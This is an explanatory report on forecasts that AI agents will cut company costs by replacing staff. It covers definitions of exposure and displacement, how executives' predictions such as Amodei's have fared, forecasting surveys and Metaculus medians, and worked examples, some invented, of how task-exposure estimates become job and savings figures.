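# Forecasts that AI agents will cut company costs by replacing staff, and how they have been tested

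## What the claim says and what would test it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps by itself, rather than only answering questions. To chase a late payment, for example, an agent can look up the invoice, check the bank account, and write and send the reminder. Executives, banks and research firms have forecast that agents and robots will take over large shares of office and manual work, and that most of companies' savings will come from employing fewer people. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The AI revolution will cut nearly $1 trillion a year*, reported an estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that companies in the S&P 500 share index would save $920 billion a year, with the largest part coming from lower payroll.

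### The terms

No definition of an AI agent is universally accepted, as the French data protection regulator, CNIL, pointed out in *Agentic AI* (2026). CNIL also noted that the OECD had identified around ten definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). The OECD's own summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its surroundings with a degree of autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. It reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a problem and work on it for long periods with little supervision. A company that announces it has "deployed agents" may therefore mean a chatbot that can look up an order, or a system that does a day's work unattended.

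A task is one piece of work. A job is the bundle of tasks that a company employs one person to do. Reading a scan is a task and radiology is a job, as Matt Robinson put it in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Researchers usually estimate it from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven AI models judge, for all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET, whether a current AI system could at least halve the time the task takes, at equal quality. They then weighted each task by the working time it fills and added up the scores for each occupation. They warn that the result is not the share of an occupation that AI will automate. It also does not show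 that AI can do the tasks alone, because a task can count as exposed when a worker still does it with AI's help.

Displacement is the loss of a job, or of work within it, because a machine now does the work. Augmentation is the use of AI to make a worker more productive without removing the job. Some writers use "displacement" only for the net fall in demand for labour after productivity gains have taken effect. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on modernising curricula, uses the word this way. Gross and net figures can differ widely. For example, a company that displaces twenty clerks may hire five people to check the machine's output.

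Headcount is the number of people a company employs, and attrition is a fall in headcount that comes from not replacing people who leave. Layoff counts don't include attrition. The delivery company UPS planned to cut up to 30,000 of its 490,000 workers in 2026 through attrition and voluntary buyouts, according to CBS News' *UPS to slash workforce by up to 30,000 jobs this year*. Companies adopting AI also seem to limit hiring before they cut existing staff. The research firm Gartner, in *Why Your Headcount Strategy Matters More Than AI Downsizing*, described restrained hiring as already in use and outright reduction as not yet in use at scale.

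### Four claims in one

The forecast that agents will cut costs by replacing staff has four parts:

1. **Capability:** AI can do the task.
2. **Use:** firms use AI for the task.
3. **Headcount:** firms employ fewer people as a result.
4. **Savings:** the payroll saved in this way accounts for most of what companies save.

Each part can hold while the next one fails.

Language models could in theory speed up many more work tasks than people use them for, at least on the data available. Massenkoff and McCrory, of the AI company Anthropic, compared estimates of what language models could speed up with records of what people use its Claude models for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, the estimate was 94% of tasks, while the observed figure was 33%. One task that a language model could speed up, but that the researchers had not seen Claude doing, is authorising drug refills and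 passing prescription details to pharmacies. They suggest that legal constraints, special software and the need for a human check hold back some tasks, and the models' own limits hold back others.

Part of that gap comes from how they measured it. The observed figure covers Claude alone, so it can miss other AI use, such as that of lawyers who rely on a specialised legal service, an example Mouchel and colleagues give. It also gives augmentation half the weight of full automation, while the theoretical figure rests on judgements about the models of early 2023. Cost also affects whether firms adopt a tool that works. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard economic model of automation, in which a firm compares the cost of doing each task with labour and with machines and picks the cheaper. Under this model, a firm would not adopt an agent that does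 a clerk's work well but costs more than the clerk once the cost of checking its output is included.

There is even less evidence that using AI reduces headcount. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of AI adoption in Denmark to administrative records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbot initiatives, and workers reported productivity benefits. Yet two years after the launch of ChatGPT, the researchers found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. The study shows that widespread chatbot use can leave the amount of paid work unchanged, but it covers only the first two years of chatbots and cannot settle what agents will do.

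Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that what matters is how cheaply a firm can split a task off from the rest of the job. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the travel agent's job, and employment of travel agents in the United States is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. Those who stayed moved upmarket, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. The accountant's job has been harder to split. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs for accountants and auditors will grow by 5% in the decade to 2034, while jobs for bookkeeping and accounting clerks fall by 6%. Clerks record transactions, while accountants also interpret tax law for particular clients, sign audits and carry the legal risk.

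Garicano calls the travel agent's job a weak bundle of tasks and the accountant's a strong one. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, turns the idea into a formal model. Tasks stay bundled when nobody can predict which one a customer will need next, when doing one makes a person better at another, or when someone has to answer for the result. Yanhui Wu spent time with a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had run its own specialised model for two years. The firm still needed human agents for delicate conversations, and a senior manager there thought that constant switching between AI and people would cost too much.

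This is a good reply to people who infer job losses directly from a list of tasks. It is weaker against the forecast that agents will learn the whole bundle, because a firm then has nothing to split. Garicano answers that organisations also need someone whom others can sue, fire or blame, and that courts, professional licences and company registers do not give AI that standing. This need may well preserve the job of the person who signs an audit, but it is less clear that it preserves the jobs of the six people who prepared it.

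Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that when automation makes a product cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment rises, and that new tasks may appear that only people can do. A firm can therefore automate some of its employees' work and still end the year with a larger staff.

A fall in headcount also doesn't prove that AI caused it. UPS spoke of deploying automation, but FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing* traces the 30,000 job cuts to a decision to carry fewer parcels for Amazon. About 60% of Amazon's business with UPS lost money. According to an analysis from the think tank Brookings, a CEO can more proudly attribute layoffs to AI than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons is called AI washing. Layoffs can also come before the AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Workforce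 cuts risk undermining AI investments*, reported Gartner research indicating that companies fund many AI projects by cutting staff, whether or not the AI ever does the work.

### The agent share of savings

A company that replaces staff with AI agents may still get most of its savings from other sources. Common cost-cutting methods affect headcount and payroll differently.

| Way of cutting costs | Headcount | Payroll |
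|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Falls | Falls |
| Attrition | Falls | Falls |
| Lower pay | No change | Falls |
| Moving work abroad | Falls at home, rises abroad | Falls |
| Cheaper suppliers | No change | No change |
| Less office space | No change | No change |

Companies mix these methods. In the accounting firm Grant Thornton's survey of finance chiefs for the first quarter of 2026, 32% planned to cut spending on consultants, 29% on staff and 29% on vendors. IndustryWeek's *Nestlé Announces 16,000 Job Cuts Over Next Two Years* reports that the company expected to save 1.0 billion Swiss francs a year by removing 12,000 white-collar posts, as part of a savings programme of 3.0 billion. Even if agents took over all of those posts, they would account for only about a third of the total savings.

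AI can also save a company money without cutting its own staff. Axios' *AI is already displacing these jobs* (2025) describes an MIT report that found firms were gaining from AI by dropping outsourcing companies and outside agencies while keeping their internal staff. People at the outsourcing company may lose their jobs, but the saving appears in the customer's accounts as lower spending on suppliers.

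A single ratio puts these distinctions together:

**agent share of savings = (payroll saved because agents took over work − cost of the AI) ÷ the company's total net savings**

Take an invented firm that saves $50 million in a year.

| Source of saving (invented example) | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payroll for work that agents took over | $20 million |
| Payroll saved by moving jobs abroad | $10 million |
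| Cheaper suppliers | $15 million |
| Less office space | $5 million |
| **Gross savings** | **$50 million** |
| Cost of the AI | −$5 million |
| **Net savings** | **$45 million** |

Payroll fell by $30 million, so the firm could truthfully announce that 60% of its gross savings came from lower payroll and that it had deployed AI agents. A reader would probably infer that the agents produced all of the payroll savings. But the agents replaced $20 million of payroll and cost $5 million, so they account for $15 million of the $45 million in net savings, or a third. If gross savings stayed at $50 million, agents would have to replace $27.5 million of payroll for their share to reach half.

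The ratio depends on how much of the payroll saving happened because of the agents. Suppose that orders were falling and the firm would have cut $8 million of the $20 million through attrition anyway. The agents then saved $12 million of payroll, and their share drops to 7/45, about 16%. Doubling the AI bill to $10 million would also lower the share, from the original third to a quarter. The choice of which savings to include in the total matters just as much. A forecaster who counts only the savings that AI brought about would put the share at this firm at 100%, because the foreign jobs, the suppliers and the offices had nothing to do with AI.

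One-off costs, which the invented firm doesn't have, make net savings depend on the period measured. Human Resources Online reported that Nestlé expected restructuring to cost twice what the job cuts would save in a year, so the cuts would take about two years to pay for themselves. An agent share should therefore be reported with the period it covers, and it means little when net savings are near zero or negative.

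### What makes a forecast testable

To be testable, a forecast of this kind needs a quantity, a date, a baseline, and a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Many public predictions lack at least one of these. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. This gives a number and a deadline, but a loss of 3% would also fit "up to half", and the prediction doesn't define which jobs count as entry-level or which year's total is the baseline. An invented example that meets all four requirements is that by December 2028, American insurers that use agents will spend 20% less on claims staff, after inflation, than in December 2025, and that the fall will be at least ten percentage points larger than at similar insurers that do not use them.

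The comparison is the hardest part to supply, because nobody can observe the same economy without AI. Researchers usually follow workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI instead, and check whether the gap between them widens. Anthropic's researchers do this with unemployment, and estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. The method would miss the effect if AI raised unemployment equally in both groups. The groups also differ in other ways that could raise or lower employment in exposed occupations. Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant labour.

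No single kind of evidence covers all four parts of the claim. The record of earlier automation forecasts shows how often predictions of job loss failed even where the technology arrived. Trials of agents on paid work test capability but give little evidence of whether a firm would buy the result. Surveys can establish whether and why firms use AI. In a survey of about 750 finance chiefs reported by ESG Dive, cutting costs ranked among the least important reasons for investing in AI. Company cases connect a particular system to particular jobs, but the account usually comes from an executive with an interest in how it is told. Employment statistics cover whole economies and include attrition as well as layoffs, but researchers have to infer the cause. The share of savings due to agents can be measured only with cost data that separate payroll from other spending, and work that agents took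 over from work that went elsewhere.

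## What executives and forecasters have predicted, and how the predictions stand

As of December 2026, it is too early to judge most of the best-known predictions by executives, because some have deadlines that have not passed and others have no deadline.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, May 2025 | AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Early end passed with unemployment low; open until 2030 |
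| Andy Jassy, Amazon, June 2025 | AI will reduce Amazon's corporate workforce | "The next few years" | Open; gives no size |
| Jim Farley, Ford, June 2025 | AI will replace half of white-collar workers in the US | None | Has no date to miss |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, November 2025 | Work will become optional | Ten to twenty years | Open until at least 2035 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft, February 2026 | AI will fully automate white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 | Open; he restated it in weaker form in June 2026 |
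| Peter McCrory, Anthropic, July 2026 | AI will not noticeably raise US unemployment within a year | July 2027 | Open |

### Amodei's prediction and its revisions

Amodei gave his figures in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). His unemployment forecast is the easier one to check, because the US government publishes the rate every month. Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (2026) that the rate was 4.2% in June 2026. It would have to rise by nearly six percentage points to reach even 10% by May 2030. Amodei said only that AI "could" do this and gave no probability, so low unemployment in 2030 would be evidence against his forecast but would not strictly refute it.

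In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. In May, however, he made a different argument at a press briefing with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job". He argued that the remaining part then grows to fill the working day, and people become about ten times as productive.

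The arithmetic follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 90% of a job in almost no time, a worker who spends all day on the other 10% can finish ten times as much. If having to check the AI's work raises the human part to 20%, the worker can finish only five times as much.

Whether anyone loses a job then depends on demand. Suppose 100 lawyers at a firm each become ten times as productive. The firm still needs all 100 only if its clients buy ten times as much legal work. If they buy three times as much, it needs 30. Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased coal use. The paradox describes cases where demand grows enough to offset the gain in efficiency, but it can't be used to predict whether legal work will be one of them.

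Amodei doubted that demand would grow soon enough, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and may therefore cause "big disruption". In June he went further and suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Both statements change the tone of the original prediction, but Lichtenberg reports no figure or date with either, so they don't replace it with anything testable.

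McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, made the clearest counter-prediction. He wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect noticeably higher unemployment a year later, "at least not because of AI". He had found that unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not worsened relative to other workers. He also found no occupation in the O\*NET database for which Claude handles every task, but he did see weaker hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs. His prediction specifies a quantity and a date, although if unemployment rose, he could still attribute the rise to something other than AI.

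### Predictions from other companies

Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, made a prediction about tasks rather than jobs. In February 2026 he claimed that AI would fully automate the tasks of accountants, lawyers and other white-collar workers within 12 to 18 months (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*). Trials on paid work can test the prediction if he meant that AI would be able to do these tasks. If he meant that firms would hand the tasks over to AI, August 2027 looks far too early, given McCrory's finding about how people use Claude.

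According to Mousicos, Suleyman said in a June podcast that AI would be an aid to office staff, not a substitute for them. This is compatible with his first statement, since a firm can automate tasks and keep the job. But it is a less bold claim, since AI already helps many office workers.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". People can also exaggerate these predictions when they repeat them. Mousicos credits Amodei with saying that AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs, but the prediction Amodei gave Axios covered only half of entry-level jobs.

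Companies that buy AI have mostly made more modest predictions, many of them about hiring. *CEOs Look to AI to Replace Workers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects several from 2025. In a memo to Amazon staff, Jassy predicted fewer people in some jobs and more in others. He wrote that it was "hard to know exactly where this nets out", but he expected the corporate workforce to shrink. He didn't say by how much, so a fall of any size would make the prediction correct. Amazon has since cut corporate jobs, which is consistent with his prediction but doesn't show that AI was the reason.

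The retailer Williams-Sonoma planned to use AI to "offset headcount growth". Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told managers to explain why AI could not do the work before asking for new staff. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said AI agents had replaced hundreds of people in human resources while the company's total employment rose. IBM's case would fit a prediction that AI displaces work but contradict one that it reduces total headcount.

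Two executives have made predictions that can't guide a company's budget for 2027. Farley, who made the boldest prediction among customers of AI, told the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2025 that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Musk, whose company Tesla is developing humanoid robots, extended the claim to manual work. He said at an investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional in perhaps ten to twenty years.

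None of these executives predicted that most of a company's savings would come from employing fewer people. The closest statement comes from the Axios journalists who interviewed Amodei. They describe a future in which business leaders "see the savings of replacing humans with AI", stop filling vacancies, and then replace workers with agents. They also say that every chief executive they had spoken to was working on how to displace workers at scale. They give a motive for cutting staff but don't compare payroll savings with other savings. The claim appears explicitly in models such as Morgan Stanley's, where lower payroll is at the top of a list of savings.

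The Axios article also reported a common view that the change would come gradually and then suddenly, perhaps in 2026. That year is nearly over, and *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Goldman Sachs economists who wrote in November that the layoff rate had "remained historically low".

### What the predictors stand to gain, and what they know

Companies that sell AI profit when investors and customers believe it can do a great deal of work. In *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh*, Scherer (2026) argues that Anthropic needs unprecedented growth to cover nearly $1 trillion of spending commitments. He quotes the company's filing for its stock market listing, which values the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion in 2025. His own rough estimate is less than $20 trillion, but this is probably low because it counts only wages and leaves out benefits and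 employers' profits.

Scherer reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic's technology could perform virtually all of this work. The passage he quotes is milder, describing the near-term opportunity as making workers more productive. Even so, a large market for AI requires replacing existing work or making it more productive on a large scale, as the investor Paul Kedrosky, whom Scherer quotes, also argues.

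AI executives also have an incentive not to predict mass unemployment, because such predictions invite regulation. In the Axios interview, Amodei proposed that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue should go to the government for redistribution, and pointed out that this was not in his economic interest. When Amodei cited the Jevons paradox a year later, Lichtenberg suggested that either new evidence had changed his mind or warnings had become too risky while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Attributing both the alarming and the reassuring statement to self-interest reveals little about either.

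Executives at AI companies see models before the public does, and their record of forecasting what models will be able to do suggests that this helps. But they can't learn from an unreleased model whether an insurer will reorganise its claims department. Anthropic also has private data on how customers use its models, and the economist who analyses that data predicts no noticeable rise in unemployment.

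### How forecasts of capability and revenue turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from roughly the previous two years with what had happened by October 2026. He drew on his own March 2025 article, a large survey of AI researchers, a detailed scenario called *AI 2027*, statements by company leaders, and answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he had joined as a forecaster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts who make precise forecasts every month.

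| Subject | Whose forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
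| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at a yearly rate | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, at a yearly rate | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd judges that the general public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd was more bullish than most but still underestimated progress. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and the other two missed because AI moved faster than he expected.

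He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would slow partway back to the older trend. He also misjudged how test scores rise over time. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so scores can look flat for years and then climb quickly.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and most of his seven cases depend on models having improved quickly, so they are closer to one large surprise than to seven. A survey with a fixed list of questions gives a more balanced picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made forecasts for 2025, many of them junior AI professionals who expected very advanced AI soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on one coding test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and underestimated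 it on a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual).

These forecasters, who already believed in fast progress, predicted test scores well but underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point, but Epoch AI calculates that a better one would have raised a typical high-end forecast only to about $19 billion.

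AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a less careful tally, gives the executives a worse record, with only one of five settled forecasts counted as correct. The misses include Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions and uses AI models to check its grades. It also grades forecasts only as right or wrong, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never comes true. According to Todd, the company leaders' usual mistake was predicting that things would happen too soon.

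### What panels and tournaments expect for jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey on employment. It collected responses from 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast the US economy twice, once based on their own beliefs about AI and once assuming a particular pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, while matching people on cost and reliability.

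Their main measure of jobs was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Median forecast of labour force participation | 2030 | 2030, rapid progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
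| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Much of the expected decline comes from an ageing population. Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall to 55% that the economists forecast by 2050, or about 10 million jobs. People who lose a job and keep looking for another still count as participating, so unemployment needs a separate forecast. Even assuming rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for unemployment was 6%, well below the bottom of Amodei's range.

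The economists disagreed widely around these medians. With rapid progress, their combined forecast for participation in 2030 ran from 53% to 64%, excluding the lowest and highest tenths. For 2050, the lower limit was below 45%. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and fewer than 150 finished the survey, which took about eight hours. They weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and location, but people willing to complete such a long survey may differ from other experts in other ways.

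The survey also closed before much of the progress that Todd describes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports how the monthly panel's forecasts had changed by spring 2026. On a ten-level scale of a technology's importance, where electricity is at level 8, the average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These changes are modest, and the scale does not measure employment.

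Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, has questions directly about employment and updates the combined forecasts continuously. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gave these medians on 5 December 2026, with the middle half of the combined forecast in brackets.

| Change in US employment since 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 0.0% (−2.3 to +1.8) | −0.9% (−6.2 to +3.2) | −2.2% (−11.3 to +4.5) |
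| Software developers | −1.4% (−6.5 to +2.5) | −6.7% (−21.9 to +5.3) | −10.4% (−31.8 to +4.9) |
| Financial specialists | −0.4% (−4.7 to +3.3) | −3.3% (−14.3 to +4.1) | −9.7% (−26.8 to +3.6) |
| Labourers and movers | – | −1.8% (−11.4 to +5.6) | −6.5% (−22.6 to +6.5) |
| Registered nurses | +3.5% (+0.3 to +6.7) | +7.7% (+0.3 to +17.9) | +11.8% (+1.4 to +28.7) |

Amodei's prediction looks less extreme when compared with the lower end of these ranges. The forecast implies about a one-in-four chance that employment in 2030 will be at least 6.2% below its 2025 level. If the labour force stayed the same size, unemployment would be about 10%. In practice, some people who lost jobs would stop looking for work and no longer count as unemployed, so the official rate would be lower.

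Metaculus also asks what would happen if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. In that case, the median forecast for 2035 is a 0.7% rise in jobs instead of a 2.2% fall. The gap of about three percentage points is a rough measure of how many jobs forecasters expect further AI progress to eliminate, although a world in which AI stalled would differ in other ways. Forecasters expect new graduates to fare worse than workers as a whole, with median unemployment forecasts of 7.9% in 2027 and 10.5% in 2035.

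These forecasts became slightly milder during 2026, while AI kept beating expectations. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported that forecasters in the first round expected total employment to fall by around 3% by 2035 and unemployment among new graduates to reach 12%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected employment growth of about 3% over the same period. The web page *AI Employment Futures* recorded a separate Metaculus question on US unemployment in 2027, for which the median forecast in spring 2026 was 6.19%. That was much gloomier than the current forecast of flat employment for the same year.

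None of the employment questions in the Metaculus table has resolved, because the earliest are about 2027. Few forecasters have answered them, with 46 predicting total employment for 2027 and 61 for 2035.

The professional forecasters on Metaculus are more doubtful about when robots could replace manual workers than about whether they eventually could. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, Ľuboš Saloky says humanoid robots remain experimental because of their high energy use, limited speed, cost and poor dexterity. Yann Riviere adds that removing seven million jobs would require building a great many robots. Software agents are less limited by manufacturing, so the forecast for office work could prove wrong much sooner.

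### Why capability forecasts were too low and job-loss forecasts too high

The panels that underestimated AI's test scores did not, on the whole, expect large job losses by now, and so far they have been right about employment. Todd had written that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while, and says most forecasters agreed. The overestimates of near-term job loss came mainly from executives such as Altman and from the wider discussion around them.

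They were right partly because a test score measures something much narrower than a job. Epoch AI notes that benchmark tasks for AI research are unusually clean, with quick feedback and few things happening at once. The measure of task length has a similar weakness. An AI that completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time fails at one in five, and somebody has to check its work to find the failures. If a day's work consisted of three such tasks and failures were independent, the AI would complete all three only about half the time.

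Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares work to a sandwich whose filling shrinks while the bread grows, because AI does more of the core tasks and people spend more time supervising and checking. Lichtenberg also cites a less flattering explanation from the political writer Richard Hanania, who thinks managers keep staff partly to have people to boss around or to share the blame. Hanania lists motives but offers no measurements. His explanation does suggest that a manager who decides on a job cut may lose by it even when the company gains, a possibility that forecasts based on capability leave out.

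Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues most often cited slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity figures. Even when a technology makes an occupation obsolete, it can take years to eliminate the jobs. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster quoted by Metaculus, points out that employment of photographic process workers took from 2010 to 2015 to fall by half.

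AI revenue can exceed every forecast while headcount barely moves, as long as customers mostly use AI to help existing staff or to replace other spending. The $100 billion in revenue is less than 1% of the roughly $12 trillion that Scherer gives for annual wages and salaries in the United States, and some of it comes from consumers and other countries. If each dollar spent on AI replaced one dollar of wages, the effect on total payroll would be hard to see. If each dollar replaced ten, the same revenue could mean a loss of up to 8% of American pay, which would be obvious.

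Goldman's economists think the job losses are delayed. They expect one more year of low hiring and low firing before AI displacement has a larger effect, and they argue that firms automate mostly during recessions. Low layoffs in 2026 fit this view and Narayanan's equally well, so they don't show which is right.

Faster progress in AI would not by itself persuade most economists of Amodei's figures. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' 80% range for workforce participation in 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61%. The top of that range is only slightly below today's level, while the bottom would mean that tens of millions of people had left the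 workforce.

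## How estimates of automatable tasks become forecasts of jobs and savings

Most forecasts of how many jobs AI will remove start from a list of tasks. Analysts rate how far AI could do or speed up each task, then assume how much of that potential firms will use and how many jobs will go as a result. Researchers can check the ratings against each other and against records of what people use AI for. The assumptions about use and job losses have much less evidence behind them, and they can affect the result more.

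### From a list of tasks to an exposure score

The standard method has six steps:

1. List the tasks in each occupation, usually from the O\*NET database.
2. Have experts or an AI model rate each task.
3. Average the ratings within each occupation, often giving more weight to the tasks that matter most or take longest.
4. Combine the occupations, weighting each by employment or by wages.
5. Assume what share of the exposed work firms will give to AI.
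6. Assume what share of that work will lead to job cuts.

Weighting by employment gives the exposed share of work, while weighting by wages gives the exposed share of total pay. In a wage-weighted total, a lawyer on $150,000 counts three times as much as a clerk on $50,000. Wage weighting tends to give a higher figure, because recent measures rate better-paid occupations as more exposed. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, found this pattern in the four newest of six measures.

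Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*. They assessed 19,265 O\*NET tasks by whether AI could halve the time needed at equal quality, meaning that the recipient would not notice or care that AI had helped. Mouchel and colleagues later reused this test.

| Label | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI cannot halve the time at equal quality | 0 |
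| E1 | A language model alone can halve the time | 1 |
| E2 | A language model can halve the time only with additional software | 0.5 |

The half score for E2 allows for the investment that the additional software would need. Eloundou and colleagues also calculated a lower bound that counts E2 tasks as zero and an upper bound that counts them in full. According to human raters, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to language models alone, and up to 49% did when other software and image tools were included. In the later *Science* version of *GPTs are GPTs*, the equivalent range was 1.8% to just over 46% of jobs.

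People and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, both rated the tasks. They agreed on 80.8% of tasks about whether a language model alone would be enough, which earned a task the label E1. That is only slightly better than chance, because each gave the label to about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. People and GPT-4 tended to disagree about tasks such as meetings, where several people would have to change their habits, and about decisions that rules or norms reserve for a person.

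The human raters knew language models well but mostly didn't work in the occupations they were rating. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a list of tasks may leave out skills a job tacitly requires. If the list doesn't represent the work, they write, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

They made no prediction about adoption, so everything a forecast adds about dates, jobs and money has to come from somewhere else.

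### How two assumptions decide the number of jobs

Take an invented occupation of 100,000 insurance claims clerks, each paid $50,000 a year, for a total pay bill of $5 billion.

| Task (invented example) | Share of working time | Label | Contribution to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering claim details | 30% | E1 | 0.30 |
| Writing to customers | 20% | E1 | 0.20 |
| Checking claims against company records | 30% | E2 | 0.15 |
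| Calming upset customers by phone | 15% | E0 | 0 |
| Inspecting damaged goods | 5% | E0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.65** |

An exposure of 0.65 represents the work of 65,000 clerks. To turn that into a number of job losses, a forecaster has to multiply again:

**jobs removed = workers × exposure × share of exposed work given to AI × share of that work that leads to job cuts**

Suppose AI costs $10,000 a year for each full-time job's worth of work it handles, including the cost of people to check its output. At that cost, three pairs of assumptions give very different results.

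| Case | Exposed work given to AI | Share of it that leads to job cuts | Jobs removed | Payroll saved | Cost of AI | Net payroll saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 10% | 1,300 | $65 million | $130 million | −$65 million |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 13,000 | $650 million | $325 million | $325 million |
| High | 90% | 80% | 46,800 | $2,340 million | $585 million | $1,755 million |

The high case removes 36 times as many jobs as the low case, although both use the same tasks and ratings. Raising exposure from its lower bound (0.50) to its upper bound (0.80) would increase job losses by only 60%. In the low case, AI costs more than the payroll it saves, so insurers would need another reason to buy it, such as settling claims faster.

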